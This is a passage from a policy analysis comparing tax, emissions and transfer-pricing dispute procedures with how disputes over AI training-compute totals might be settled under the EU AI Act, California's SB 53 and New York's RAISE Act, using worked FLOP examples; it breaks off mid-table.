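A later tribunal added that the arithmetic must be sound and any sample must be representative. According to Tax Adviser, HMRC's manual also suggests that officers should have two separate pieces of evidence that a business has understated its tax.

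The requirement that a tax assessment reflect "best" judgment is less demanding than it sounds. In *Argosy* (1971), an appeal from Guyana, the Privy Council accepted that such an assessment may involve some guesswork. In *Rahman* (1998), a case about a restaurant, the High Court said that a tribunal should not strike down an assessment merely because it would have judged the matter differently. The tribunal can still change the amount. In *Pegasus Birds Ltd v Commissioners of HM Customs and Excise* (2004), the Court of Appeal told tribunals to concentrate on finding the correct amount of tax, with the burden of proof on the taxpayer.

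Taxation's *Wholesale Clearance UK Ltd (TC5027)* (2016) reports the case most like a compute dispute. The company's annual accounts showed more sales than its VAT returns, and HMRC assessed £27,768 on the difference, later reducing this to £17,614 because the rest was outside the four-year time limit. A personal tragedy had left the company's accountant unable to explain the gap, but the tribunal still accepted that HMRC had used its best judgment. By the same logic, a developer could not defeat an estimate just because the engineer who ran the disputed jobs had left.

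HMRC sometimes loses. In one case, it suspected a Chinese restaurant of hiding takings and assessed £61,314 in VAT, along with corporation tax and penalties. The First-tier Tribunal found that HMRC had not used its best judgment and allowed the appeal.

### The presumption of correctness in the United States

In an American tax trial, the court presumes that the IRS's figure is correct. In *Taxpayer Bill of Rights 3*, a report for Congress, Morris (1999) explained that the taxpayer traditionally had to prove that the figure was probably wrong, and that "ties went to the government". The main justification was that taxpayers usually control the evidence. The US Tax Court's *Rule 142. Burden of Proof* keeps this default. The presumption has limits, especially when the IRS alleges unreported income. In *Weimerskirch* (1979), a federal appeals court refused to apply it because the IRS had no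 evidence linking the taxpayer to the drug sales it wanted to tax.

Honest testimony may not be enough to overcome the presumption. In *Hon Pui Yip* (2007), according to the Journal of Accountancy, the Tax Court found a taxpayer's testimony about $276,362 of business expenses sincere but disallowed them all because the taxpayer had no records. An engineer who sincerely remembered the disputed jobs as failed experiments might fare no better without records.

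American courts can also allow part of a claim. In *Cohan* (1930), the entertainer George M. Cohan had clearly spent money on business travel and entertainment but had kept no accounts. The appeals court held that the tax authorities should allow a reasonable estimate, but that the estimate could weigh heavily against him because the missing records were his own fault. Congress later required proper records for travel and some other expenses.

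In 1998 Congress responded to complaints that taxpayers had to prove their innocence by adding section 7491 to the tax code. It moves the burden of proof on a factual issue to the IRS if the taxpayer offers credible evidence, has kept the required records and has cooperated. But a company qualifies only if its net worth is at most $7 million and it has no more than 500 employees. Hardly any company that could afford to train a model on 8,000 H100s would qualify. Even for taxpayers who qualify, Morris thought the change might mean only that they would win when the evidence was evenly balanced.

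### Conservative estimates of emissions

EU law already uses estimates of this kind outside taxation. Under the EU emissions trading system, operators of power plants and factories must hand over an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. They measure their own emissions and have an independent verifier check the annual report. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) requires them to keep the relevant data for at least ten years. If an operator misses the deadline for a verified report, or its report breaks the rules, Article 70 obliges the national authority to estimate its emissions conservatively, using assumptions that should ensure no underestimate.

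The European Commission's *Making conservative estimates for emissions in accordance with Article 70* (2013), guidance on an earlier version of the rule, keeps this within bounds. The authority should first identify exactly which data are missing, ask the operator for substitutes and estimate only the gap. If the data exist and the operator merely sent them late, it should add nothing. Otherwise it should aim for a figure that equals or exceeds the true one 95% of the time. When good historical records exist, one recommended formula is

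estimate = S + 2σ,

where S is the value those records suggest and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary.

### Estimating the disputed compute

The simplest tax approach would count everything the developer cannot document. In the worked example, it would count all 2.2×10^24 FLOP of disputed jobs, putting the model over the threshold at 1.03×10^25 FLOP. The developer would then have to show that at least 0.3×10^24 FLOP, about 14% of the disputed compute, went into failed experiments.

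The emissions formula could give a different answer. Suppose the developer has complete records of similar jobs from earlier months, and on average 50% of their compute counted, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The conservative share is then 50% + 2 × 15%, or 80%. This adds 1.76×10^24 FLOP to the 8.1×10^24 of undisputed training passes, for a total of 9.86×10^24, just below the threshold. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the share would be 90% and the total about 1.01×10^25. The method is fairer than counting everything because it gives the developer credit for partial records. But its accuracy depends on how similar the earlier jobs are, and a developer could choose the months that suited it best.

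Both approaches give developers a strong reason to keep their logs, but under the current AI Act they may benefit from deleting them.

It would still be unfair to introduce such a rule without first telling developers which records to keep. Taxpayers and factory operators have detailed record-keeping duties, but the AI Act does not expressly require developers to keep job logs. Article 53(6) lets the European Commission amend the list of required documentation to keep up with technology, so the Commission might be able to add the logs without new legislation. The power to estimate a missing figure would be harder to add, since neither the Act nor the Commission's procedural regulation grants it. Until legislators create that power, the Commission would have to rely on the reasoning in *Zalando*, which is under appeal.

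### Classification without a fine

A wrong estimate usually does limited damage in tax, because the taxpayer overpays roughly in proportion to the error. Near the systemic-risk threshold, however, a 3% error in a compute estimate can determine whether a whole set of duties applies. VAT has a similar threshold. British businesses have to register once their taxable turnover over 12 months passes a limit, set at £90,000 in April 2024, and HMRC can use an estimate to decide that a business should have registered.

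The Commission could fairly use an estimate to decide whether a developer must meet the systemic-risk duties from then on. The developer holds the evidence, can correct the figure and, if the estimate was wrong, would mainly bear the cost of extra testing and security. To avoid a retroactive finding against the developer, legislators could make a classification based on an estimate take effect only when the Commission notifies the developer, as designations under Article 52(4) already do.

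A fine for the missed notification, by contrast, would punish the developer without proof that it had crossed the threshold, and EU law requires proof of both the infringement and fault. European human rights law similarly distinguishes tax assessments from tax penalties. In *Ferrazzini* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that an ordinary tax assessment falls outside the right to a fair trial in civil cases. In *Jussila* (2006), it treated a Finnish VAT surcharge of about €300 as a criminal charge, although one that did not always require an oral hearing.

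Emissions trading also separates the two questions to some extent. An operator that hands over too few allowances pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each missing tonne, without proof of fault. But in *Nordzucker* (C-148/14, 2015), the Court of Justice held that this automatic penalty does not apply if the operator handed over enough allowances to cover the emissions in its verified report and the authority later found that the report understated them. National authorities have to deal with the error under other penalty rules.

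The United States offers less protection. The IRS must prove tax fraud by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than more likely than not. For lesser penalties, the 1998 reform requires the IRS to produce evidence first, but only when the taxpayer is an individual. A company may therefore have to disprove both the IRS's figure and the penalty based on it.

### Penalties graded by fault

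Both tax systems set penalties as a share of the tax at stake, and the share depends on the taxpayer's fault.

| | Careless error | Deliberate error |
|---|---|---|
| UK VAT | Up to 30% | Up to 70%, or 100% if the taxpayer concealed it |
| US income tax | Usually 20% | 75% for fraud |
| AI Act, model providers | One cap based on turnover | The same cap |

A British business that understated its VAT by £1 million would pay no penalty for the error if it had taken reasonable care. It could pay up to £300,000 if it had been careless and up to £1 million if it had made the error deliberately and hidden it. The penalty for carelessness can fall to zero if the business reports the mistake before it has reason to think HMRC will find it.

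Article 101 of the AI Act sets the same maximum fine for a developer that carelessly misjudged its chips' utilisation and for one that renamed jobs to hide them. In the text published by the European Commission, the article's list of factors for setting the fine does not mention intent separately, unlike the list in Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems. The Commission can still treat intent as part of the infringement's gravity, so it could publish lower ranges for careless errors and for mistakes that developers report themselves. It could not directly copy the percentages used for tax penalties, because they apply to unpaid tax, and a wrong compute figure creates none.

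### What a compute appeal could borrow

IRS Appeals can settle a case by weighing each side's chances in court, so a taxpayer with a fairly strong argument might pay 40% of the disputed tax. This would not work for classifying a model, which is either over the compute threshold or not. The British review is a better fit because an official who had not worked on the case could recheck the arithmetic and the treatment of each group of jobs, and might catch a utilisation error in weeks rather than years.

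The tax courts are also better placed than the General Court to settle disputes about facts. Tax Court judges specialise in tax and normally decide for themselves what the taxpayer owes, and the First-tier Tribunal can replace HMRC's VAT figure with its own. The General Court could annul a classification based on a miscount but not correct it.

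## What transfer-pricing disputes offer as a model

The two sides in a dispute over training compute may both have complete logs and still disagree about the chips' average utilisation or which jobs count. Tax authorities have long experience of similar disagreements in transfer pricing, which covers the prices that companies in one group charge each other across borders. Most VAT disputes, by contrast, start with missing or unreliable records.

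### The arm's-length principle

Suppose a parent company in country A makes a component for €60 and sells it to its subsidiary in country B, which sells it to customers for €100. The group earns €40 on each component whatever the internal price, but that price determines how much of the profit each country can tax. At an internal price of €70, the parent earns €10 and the subsidiary €30, and at €90 the amounts are reversed.

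Under the arm's-length principle, the two companies must use the price that independent companies would have agreed in similar circumstances. If A's tax authority finds that unrelated buyers pay €90 for similar components, it can tax the parent as if it had charged €90 rather than €70. Unless B reduces the subsidiary's taxable profit by €20, the group pays tax on that €20 twice.

To price a transaction within a corporate group, economists may look for a similar deal between unrelated companies, or compare the subsidiary's profits with those of independent companies that do similar work. Good comparisons are often hard to find, especially for patents and brands that a company never licenses to outsiders. Economists also depend largely on the group's own data, and honest experts can arrive at very different prices.

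Like a transfer price, a compute total depends on a method and on data that the company holds. But a transfer price describes a hypothetical deal, whereas the chips performed a definite number of operations. Transfer pricing is therefore most useful as a model where the logs leave room for judgment, such as when estimating the average utilisation of an old training run.

### Standard documentation

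Large multinational groups prepare standard documents under rules drawn up by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. A master file describes the whole group, and a local file explains one company's transactions and the method behind each price. Groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million also file a country-by-country report on where they earn their income and pay their taxes. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026), which reviewed the rules in 142 jurisdictions, credits these reports with helping tax authorities assess risk. An authority may use the reports to decide whom to audit, but it must analyse the prices before changing anyone's tax.

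A developer could file something similar each year, listing the chip-hours it used on every cluster, who supplied the chips and which models it trained on them. If its declared models accounted for only 60% of the hours, the AI Office would have a good reason to ask about the rest. A more detailed file for each model could set out the formula, the utilisation measurements and the jobs the developer had excluded.

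Tax authorities can also penalise poor documentation separately from the tax itself. According to the OECD's *Manual on Effective Mutual Agreement Procedures (2026 Edition)* (2026), such a penalty may stand even if the authority later withdraws its adjustment. Under a similar rule, a developer that kept no job logs could be fined even if its model turned out to be below the compute threshold.

### When experts disagree in court

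In American transfer-pricing trials, both the company and the IRS usually call economists as witnesses. The company has to show that the IRS acted arbitrarily or unreasonably, so it can lose even if its own method is defensible.

In 2010 Facebook agreed to share development costs with its Irish subsidiary. The subsidiary got the right to use Facebook's existing platform outside the United States and Canada, and had to pay the American parent for that right. The IRS valued the platform at $19.9 billion by forecasting its income and discounting that income to a present value. Such a valuation depends heavily on the discount rate. At 10%, €100 due in ten years is worth about €39 today, and at 15% it is worth about €25.

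In *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the U.S. Tax Court accepted the IRS's method but not its inputs. The court raised the discount rate and let the Irish subsidiary keep more of the income for its local sales and marketing, according to *Tax Court Issues Split Ruling*, by the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The accounting firm Weaver reports in *A Tale of Two Wins* that the value fell to $7.8 billion, which was much closer to Facebook's figure. A judge in a compute case could similarly accept the Commission's formula and change only the utilisation figure.

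Since the ruling, the IRS has sought $15.95 billion in tax and penalties from Facebook's parent company, Meta, under a rule that lets it revise such a price in light of later profits. Law360's *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case* reports Meta's complaint that the IRS is valuing the same assets again by another method. This second case was still in the Tax Court in September 2026.

The medical device maker Medtronic has been arguing for even longer about the royalties its Puerto Rican factory owed the American parent in 2005 and 2006. Medtronic based its figure on a licence it had agreed with an outside company, while the IRS compared the factory's profits with those of independent manufacturers. In its first decision, the Tax Court adjusted Medtronic's method and found it had underpaid by $26.7 million in 2005 and overpaid by $12.4 million in 2006, according to KPMG's *Eighth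 Circuit* (2025). An appeals court overturned this in 2018 because the Tax Court had not made enough factual findings.

The Tax Court then devised its own method. In September 2025 the appeals court rejected both that method and Medtronic's, and sent the case back a second time, as Miller & Chevalier's *Eighth Circuit Remands Medtronic Transfer Pricing Case (Again)* explains. The case still seems to be unresolved. Judges in a compute case could also have their method rejected on appeal if they combined the two sides' calculations into a third that neither side had argued for. They would have less reason to do this if the law specified which method to use when the hardware and architecture formulas give different results.

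Coca-Cola's dispute is the largest of the three and arose from an earlier settlement. In 1996 the company and the IRS agreed how to divide the profits of its foreign concentrate plants for 1987 to 1995. Each plant kept 10% of its sales and half of the remaining profit, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Do Investors Understand the Stakes of Coca-Cola’s $18B Tax Case?* If a plant sold $100 of concentrate and the total profit was $60, it kept $10 plus half of the remaining $50, or $35, and the American parent got $25.

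Coca-Cola kept using this split after 1995. For 2007 to 2009, however, the IRS compared the plants' profits with those of independent bottlers and moved about $9 billion of income to the parent. The Tax Court upheld the change in 2020. Coca-Cola has paid $6 billion in tax and interest and could owe another $14 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Urges Coca-Cola Court Against Relying on 3M Tax Dispute Win* (2026). In its appeal, the company called the IRS's change of method a "classic bait and switch", as Thomson Reuters reports in *11th Circuit Weighs Coca-Cola, IRS Clash Over Transfer Pricing Methodology Change-Up*. The appeals court heard the case in late June 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet.

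### Agreeing on the method in advance

An advance pricing agreement covers future years, whereas Coca-Cola's agreement covered only past ones. The company proposes a method and supplies the data behind it, the tax authority checks both, and the two sides agree on how to set prices for a fixed period, often five years. In a bilateral agreement, the tax authorities of two countries accept the same method. The company then reports each year that it has followed the agreement. The agreement also lists critical assumptions, such as the company keeping the same line of business, and the parties must renegotiate or cancel it if an assumption no longer holds.

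Advance pricing agreements are popular but slow. Bilateral agreements granted in 2024 took 39.6 months on average, according to the OECD's *Tax certainty* (2025). In the United States, the median for 2025 was 41.6 months. The IRS completed 110 agreements that year, down from 142 the year before, and had 622 pending, according to the tax news site RegFollower, which links the decline to staff cuts. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take more than five years, even with no new applications.

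For training compute, a developer and the AI Office could agree on a counting method before the large training run begins. The agreement might specify:

- the formula, and how the developer will measure utilisation
- the clusters and cloud companies it will use
- how to count a batch of synthetic data that it rejects but uses to tune the next batch
- the date by which data must be public to qualify for exclusion
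- which logs it will keep, and who will receive their hashes

Such an agreement would have prevented most of the dispute in the worked example. If the developer had agreed to count the operations in sample training steps, nobody would have needed to choose between 37% and 38% utilisation a year later. It could also have agreed to register each experiment before starting it and to record what happened to the output, which would have documented the purpose of the 2.2×10^24 FLOP of disputed jobs. The critical assumptions could include the number of clusters and the numerical precision, so a developer would have to tell the AI Office if it rented extra chips halfway through.

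The AI Act does not provide for such agreements, though the two sides could discuss a method in a structured dialogue. Their legal effect would be limited. EU courts protect a company that relied on precise assurances from an authority, but not if the assurances contradict the law. If the Commission agreed that rejected batches didn't count and the Court of Justice later held that they did, the developer would have a good defence against a fine, but its model could still be over the threshold. An agreement should list the models it covers and set out what happens when it expires, so that a developer doesn't rely on an old method as Coca-Cola did.

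### Negotiation between tax authorities

When countries A and B tax the same €20, the group can ask for a mutual agreement procedure under the countries' tax treaty, normally within three years of the first notice of the adjustment. The authority that receives the request checks whether the objection seems justified. If it can't solve the problem alone, it negotiates with the other country's authority.

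The officials exchange position papers and meet, but the taxpayer takes no part in their negotiations. The officials must try in good faith to agree, but they don't have to succeed. If they disagree on principle, the OECD still encourages them to look for a figure within an acceptable range. The figure must fit the treaty, be defensible in both countries and set no precedent. A and B might settle on €80. The taxpayer then usually has a month or two to accept the result and drop any related court case, or it can reject the result and go to court.

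The latest OECD statistics appear to be those for 2024, which cover 141 jurisdictions:

| Mutual agreement procedure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Average time, transfer-pricing cases | 30.9 months |
| Average time, other cases | 24.5 months |
| All cases fully resolved | 76% |
| All cases closed without agreement | 4% |

According to the accounting network BDO, governments closed 1,119 transfer-pricing cases in 2024 and fully removed the double taxation in 75.7% of them. Another 12.5% ended in partial relief or relief under national law. These are good results for a procedure that doesn't require agreement, but they are weak evidence that the agreed prices were accurate, because a government can remove double taxation by accepting a doubtful figure.

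The transfer-pricing procedure requires two governments with competing claims, whereas under the AI Act the Commission decides alone. It would fit better if the EU and another government reached conflicting totals for the same training run. But one of its rules could help in a purely European case. The OECD advises that the auditors who proposed an adjustment should stay out of the negotiations, except to clarify facts. Officials new to the case, as in a British VAT review, could discuss the utilisation figure with the developer's engineers.

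### Binding arbitration

Some treaties require arbitration if the two tax authorities can't agree, usually after two years and only if the taxpayer requests it. Most commonly, each authority appoints one panel member, and those two choose a chair, preferably from a third country. The taxpayer is not a party to the arbitration and usually has no say in how the panel works.

The OECD describes two main ways for the panel to decide:

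| | Last-best-offer arbitration | Independent opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Each authority submits | A short proposal with its figure, and a position paper | Its documents and legal arguments |
| The panel may choose | One of the two figures, without changes | Any figure |
| Reasons | None | Usually in writing |
| Suggested time limit | 60 days after the last reply | 365 days after the chair's appointment |

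Suppose A offers €90 as the price of the component, B offers €70 and the panel thinks €78 is right. The panel picks €70 because it is closer. If A had offered €84, A's figure would have been closer and A would have won. An extreme offer is therefore risky, which should push both sides towards reasonable figures. In the Facebook case, the court arrived at $7.8 billion. A panel with the same estimate would have chosen the company's valuation over the IRS's $19.9 billion.

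Few tax disputes reach an arbitration panel. Officials told the OECD that they try much harder to settle after about 18 months, as the arbitration deadline approaches. Some governments still refuse to include arbitration in their treaties, mainly because they don't want outsiders to decide their tax claims, lack experience with arbitration, or worry about the cost.

EU member states have less choice, because *Council Directive (EU) 2017/1852* (2017) gives taxpayers a right to have disputes between member states resolved and sets a deadline for each step. It applies to complaints submitted from 1 July 2019 about tax years from 2018 onwards, according to Wolters Kluwer's *EU sets the standard for international tax dispute resolution*.

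| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The taxpayer complains to both authorities | 3 years from the first notice |
| The authorities accept or reject the complaint | 6 months; silence counts as acceptance |
| They negotiate | 2 years, or 3 if one of them justifies it in writing |
| The taxpayer asks for an Advisory Commission | 50 days |
| The authorities set it up | 120 days |
| The Advisory Commission gives its opinion | 6 months, or up to 9 |
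| The authorities make the final decision | 6 months |

These steps can take about four years from complaint to decision, or a little over five with both extensions. The Advisory Commission includes officials from both authorities and independent experts. Its opinion binds the authorities unless they agree on a different solution. If the authorities don't set up the commission, the taxpayer can go to a national court. Member states can agree to use last-best-offer arbitration instead.

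### Choosing between two compute totals

Suppose EU legislators introduced last-best-offer arbitration for compute disputes. The developer offers 8.5×10^24 FLOP and the AI Office offers 1.2×10^25. The midpoint is

(8.5×10^24 + 1.2×10^25) ÷ 2 = 1.025×10^25 FLOP.

A panel that estimates 9.9×10^24 picks the developer's figure, which is 1.4×10^24 away from its estimate, over the AI Office's, which is 2.1×10^24 away. A panel that estimates 1.03×10^25 picks the AI Office's figure, which is 1.7×10^24 away, over the developer's, which is 1.8×10^24 away. In both cases, the chosen figure is on the same side of the threshold as the panel's estimate.

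A panel that must choose whichever party's figure is closer to its own estimate may have to choose one on the other side of the threshold. Suppose the developer reports 8.5×10^24 FLOP, the other party claims 1.2×10^25, and the panel estimates 1.01×10^25. The panel believes the model is over the 1×10^25 threshold, but it has to choose the developer's figure because it is closer, so the systemic-risk duties don't apply. The same happens with any estimate between 1×10^25 and 1.025×10^25, the midpoint of the two figures. If the midpoint were below the threshold, the error would go the other way and could impose the duties on a model the panel thought was too small.

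Both sides would also have an incentive to game their offers. A developer would benefit about as much from a total of 9.9×10^24 as from 8.5×10^24, since both are below the threshold. If it offered 9.9×10^24, the midpoint would rise to 1.095×10^25, and it could win even if the panel thought the model was 9% over. The AI Office could respond by offering 1.01×10^25, which would bring the midpoint back to exactly 10^25. The panel would then be deciding only whether the model was over the threshold, which it could do without the offers. In a tax case, by contrast, a government that moderates its offer gives up revenue if it wins, so it has a reason not to moderate it more than necessary.

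An independent opinion is a better fit because, like a good expert report, it could give a separate figure for each group of jobs and leave their classification to the Commission. It would also be useful to follow the OECD's advice for last-best-offer cases that depend on a legal question, which is that each side should propose a figure for every possible answer. A developer might submit one total that includes compute for rejected synthetic data and another that excludes it. If a court later changed the rule, the parties would not have to recount everything.

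EU law might not allow the panel to do more than establish facts. In *Meroni* (9/56, 1958), the Court of Justice held that an EU institution may not delegate wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. Measuring operations on a cluster involves much less discretion than deciding what the AI Act means by cumulative compute. Even on factual questions, the safest design would probably leave the final decision to the public authority, as the 2017 directive does, and allow the EU courts to review it.

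### Why a threshold is harder to settle than a price

Countries A and B can settle on a price of €80 and each tax €20 of profit, but a compromise on training compute still puts the model on one side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so one party loses completely. The midpoint between the developer's figure of 8.5×10^24 FLOP and the AI Office's 1.2×10^25 is 1.025×10^25, which is over the threshold. If the AI Office had opened with 1.1×10^25, the midpoint would have been 9.75×10^24, and the developer would have won. A negotiated midpoint can look fair even though the outcome depends entirely on the two sides' opening figures.

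Tax authorities settle some yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a permanent establishment (a taxable presence) in a country. But once they agree that it has one, they can still bargain over how much profit belongs there. The AI Act offers no comparable way to divide the systemic-risk duties.

The two kinds of dispute also differ in who a bad compromise harms. When a tax authority gives up part of a claim, the treasury loses money. A bad compromise over training compute can harm people who have no part in the negotiation, whom the systemic-risk duties exist to protect. The Commission should not accept a total of 9.9×10^24 FLOP merely because proving a higher one would be expensive, especially if its own expert thinks the model is over the threshold.

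The Commission could still agree with the developer on a utilisation figure that both sides' engineers consider accurate, or take cooperation into account when it sets a fine. In a close case, the developer could notify the model and meet the duties from then on, and the Commission could decide not to pursue a fine for the earlier period. This would protect the public without requiring the parties to invent a total. If the developer instead paid money and the Commission treated the model as below the threshold, the developer would be buying an exemption from the safety rules.

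### Secrecy and delay

Tax settlements are mostly secret. Arbitration decisions set no precedent, and the OECD advises against publishing them in full. If compute disputes worked this way, other developers could not learn how the AI Office treats a rejected batch of data or check whether it had treated a rival more generously. Such favouritism has occurred in tax. In *Commission v Ireland* (C-465/20 P, 2024), the Court of Justice confirmed that Irish tax rulings had given Apple an unlawful advantage, and Ireland had to recover about €13 billion.

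The AI Office could publish each counting rule it applies and still keep the company's data confidential, because the rule usually reveals very little. For example, it could state that a rejected batch counts if the developer used it to tune a later one, without giving the size of the cluster or the amount of data. The 2017 tax directive already provides for publishing summaries of final decisions. The OECD warns that readers may recognise a taxpayer even from an anonymous summary. That risk would be greater for AI developers because so few are near 10^25 FLOP, but the AI Office could reduce it by publishing rules from several cases together.

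Delay is the more serious objection. An average bilateral pricing agreement takes about 24 times as long as the 50-day training run in the worked example. Ordinary negotiations over transfer-pricing cases have a 24-month target, and Bloomberg Tax's *OECD’s Tax Dispute Resolution Programs Are a Welcome First Step* names only Switzerland, Spain and Denmark as having met it. A developer might have replaced the disputed model twice by the time a case is resolved.

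Much of the delay in tax agreements comes from work that a compute agreement would not need, such as finding comparable companies and reconciling the claims of two governments. The AI Office could publish standard terms for all developers and negotiate only the exceptions, ideally within about a month. It would need enough engineers to avoid a backlog like the American one, which built up as demand grew and staff numbers fell.

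For disputes after training, a short deadline would help only if missing it had consequences. Under the 2017 directive, a tax authority that fails to answer a complaint in time is treated as having accepted it. A compute rule could send the case to a panel if the two sides had not agreed within 60 days, and require the developer to meet the systemic-risk duties until the panel reported. That would remove the developer's incentive to stall. The temporary duties could lapse if the AI Office failed to appoint its panel member on time, which would discourage it from stalling too.

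## Who would decide in the United States and between states

No American agency has the European Commission's power to decide that a model has crossed a compute threshold and then fine its developer. A 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The main American laws based on training compute are now California's and New York's. In both states, a dispute over a model's total would normally go to court, where the state attorney general would have to prove the figure.

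### California and New York

California's law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53. It also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

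| | SB 53, as signed | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold for a "frontier model" | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The same |
| Who can be sued for penalties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What they report | Safety framework, a report on each new model, serious incidents, risks from internal use | The same, plus a statement about the company |
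| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who sues | Attorney general only | Attorney general |
| Court | None named; normally a state trial court | None named; normally a state trial court |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Neither law requires a developer to report its training compute. A dispute would more likely start over a missing document, such as when a developer releases a model without the required report because it thinks it used less than 10^26 operations. The attorney general would then have to prove that it used more. Evidence of the developer's plans could help, since both laws define a frontier developer partly by the compute it *intends* to use.

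Both laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A wrong compute figure does not clearly break these rules, because it is not in itself a statement about risk. The attorney general would have a better case if the framework promised extra tests above a certain amount of compute and the developer understated the total to avoid them.

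State lawyers can obtain some evidence that the AI Office cannot. General investigation laws in both states let the attorney general subpoena third parties, including cloud companies, though the attorney general may have to go through another state's courts if the recipient is there. But nobody routinely audits the records. California's legislators dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

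An engineer could also report a violation. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees who handle the risk of serious incidents, which may exclude someone who schedules cluster jobs. California's general whistleblower law would still cover that person's report that the developer had broken SB 53.

New York could go further without new legislation. Its office may add reporting requirements by regulation, and it can decide what information large developers must include in their disclosure statements. So far, the list in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. If the office added training compute, it could fine a developer $1,000 for each day a false figure went uncorrected, or $365,000 for a full year, after notice and a hearing. This would resemble the Commission's procedure on a smaller scale, with the agency deciding first and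 a court reviewing the decision later.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered, which is hard when coverage depends on a FLOP total.

### Persuading a court first

An attorney general has to persuade a court before a developer owes a penalty, whereas the Commission imposes the fine itself and the developer then has to challenge it.

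The American procedure gives a developer more chances to test the evidence. Before trial, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. At trial, the developer's lawyers can cross-examine the state's compute expert about the choice between 37% and 38% utilisation. The court can allow only outside lawyers and experts to see secret logs, much as the Commission can.

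However, the attorney general could win on evidence too weak for a European Commission fine, because the standard of proof is lower. In an ordinary civil case, the state only has to show that its version is more likely than not to be true.

The amounts at stake also differ. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion risks a penalty of up to €600 million in the EU and up to $1 million for a single violation in California. Experts' fees in a California case could equal much of the penalty, so both sides would have good reason to settle without establishing the total compute.

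### Federal proposals

Several proposals in Congress would create a federal decision-maker:

| Proposal | Who would check | Reported penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Schatz-Warner bill, September 2026 | AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Licensed private verifiers, reporting to a federal centre | Up to $1 million per day |
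| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Department of Energy | At least $1 million per day |

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), which is also the source of the $250,000 figure. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to share new models with the government before release. The two senators and a colleague tried unsuccessfully to force a vote. Neither account describes a procedure for resolving disputed facts, or specifies who would have to prove a compute total or whether the Board or a court would impose the penalty.

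In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a person accused of securities fraud has a constitutional right to a jury when the financial regulator seeks civil penalties, so the regulator could not impose them through its own judges. Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. A developer accused of misreporting its compute would rely on it, since the accusation resembles fraud. The Board might be able to investigate and calculate a compute total but then have to prove it to a jury. Daily penalties would give the developer a strong reason to settle first, because a single violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million.

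The House draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have large developers hire a licensed outside verifier to check their compliance every six months. The results would go to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Roll Call reports that material misrepresentations could cost up to $1 million a day. But the verifiers would mainly judge safety. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill text from July, defines their assessment as a review of how adequately the largest developers manage catastrophic risk. A verifier might notice a missing cluster, but that definition does not require a FLOP count.

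The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department set up a testing programme within 90 days, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Another bill would use dollar thresholds instead of FLOP. It would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. Accountants could check the computing figure against invoices, but the amount of compute it represents depends on prices. At 38% utilisation, $100 million buys about 6.8×10^25 FLOP at $2 per H100-hour and about 4.5×10^25 at $3. A developer with its own chips could dispute their hourly value for years.

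A separate proposal would require large data centres to report their electricity use each year for publication, with penalties of up to $100,000 a day for materially misleading reports, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. An investigator could compare the electricity figures with the clusters a developer had listed.

None of these proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

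The House draft would suspend state rules on AI development for three years, even though its own provisions closely track SB 53 and the RAISE Act (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). A Senate draft would also displace state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). President Trump has tried by executive order to stop states from regulating AI, and senators led by Schatz want to repeal the order (Office of Sen. Schatz, *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium*). But an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, so SB 53 still applies and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on schedule.

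### One training run, two lawful totals

The dispute in the worked example doesn't affect whether the model meets the threshold in California's SB 53, because even the model's higher total is only about a tenth of that threshold. Suppose instead that the developer trains a model ten times as large, and that all the disputed jobs produced non-public synthetic data for it.

| Part of the log total | FLOP | EU | California |
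|---|---|---|---|
| Training passes | 8.1×10^25 | Counts | Counts |
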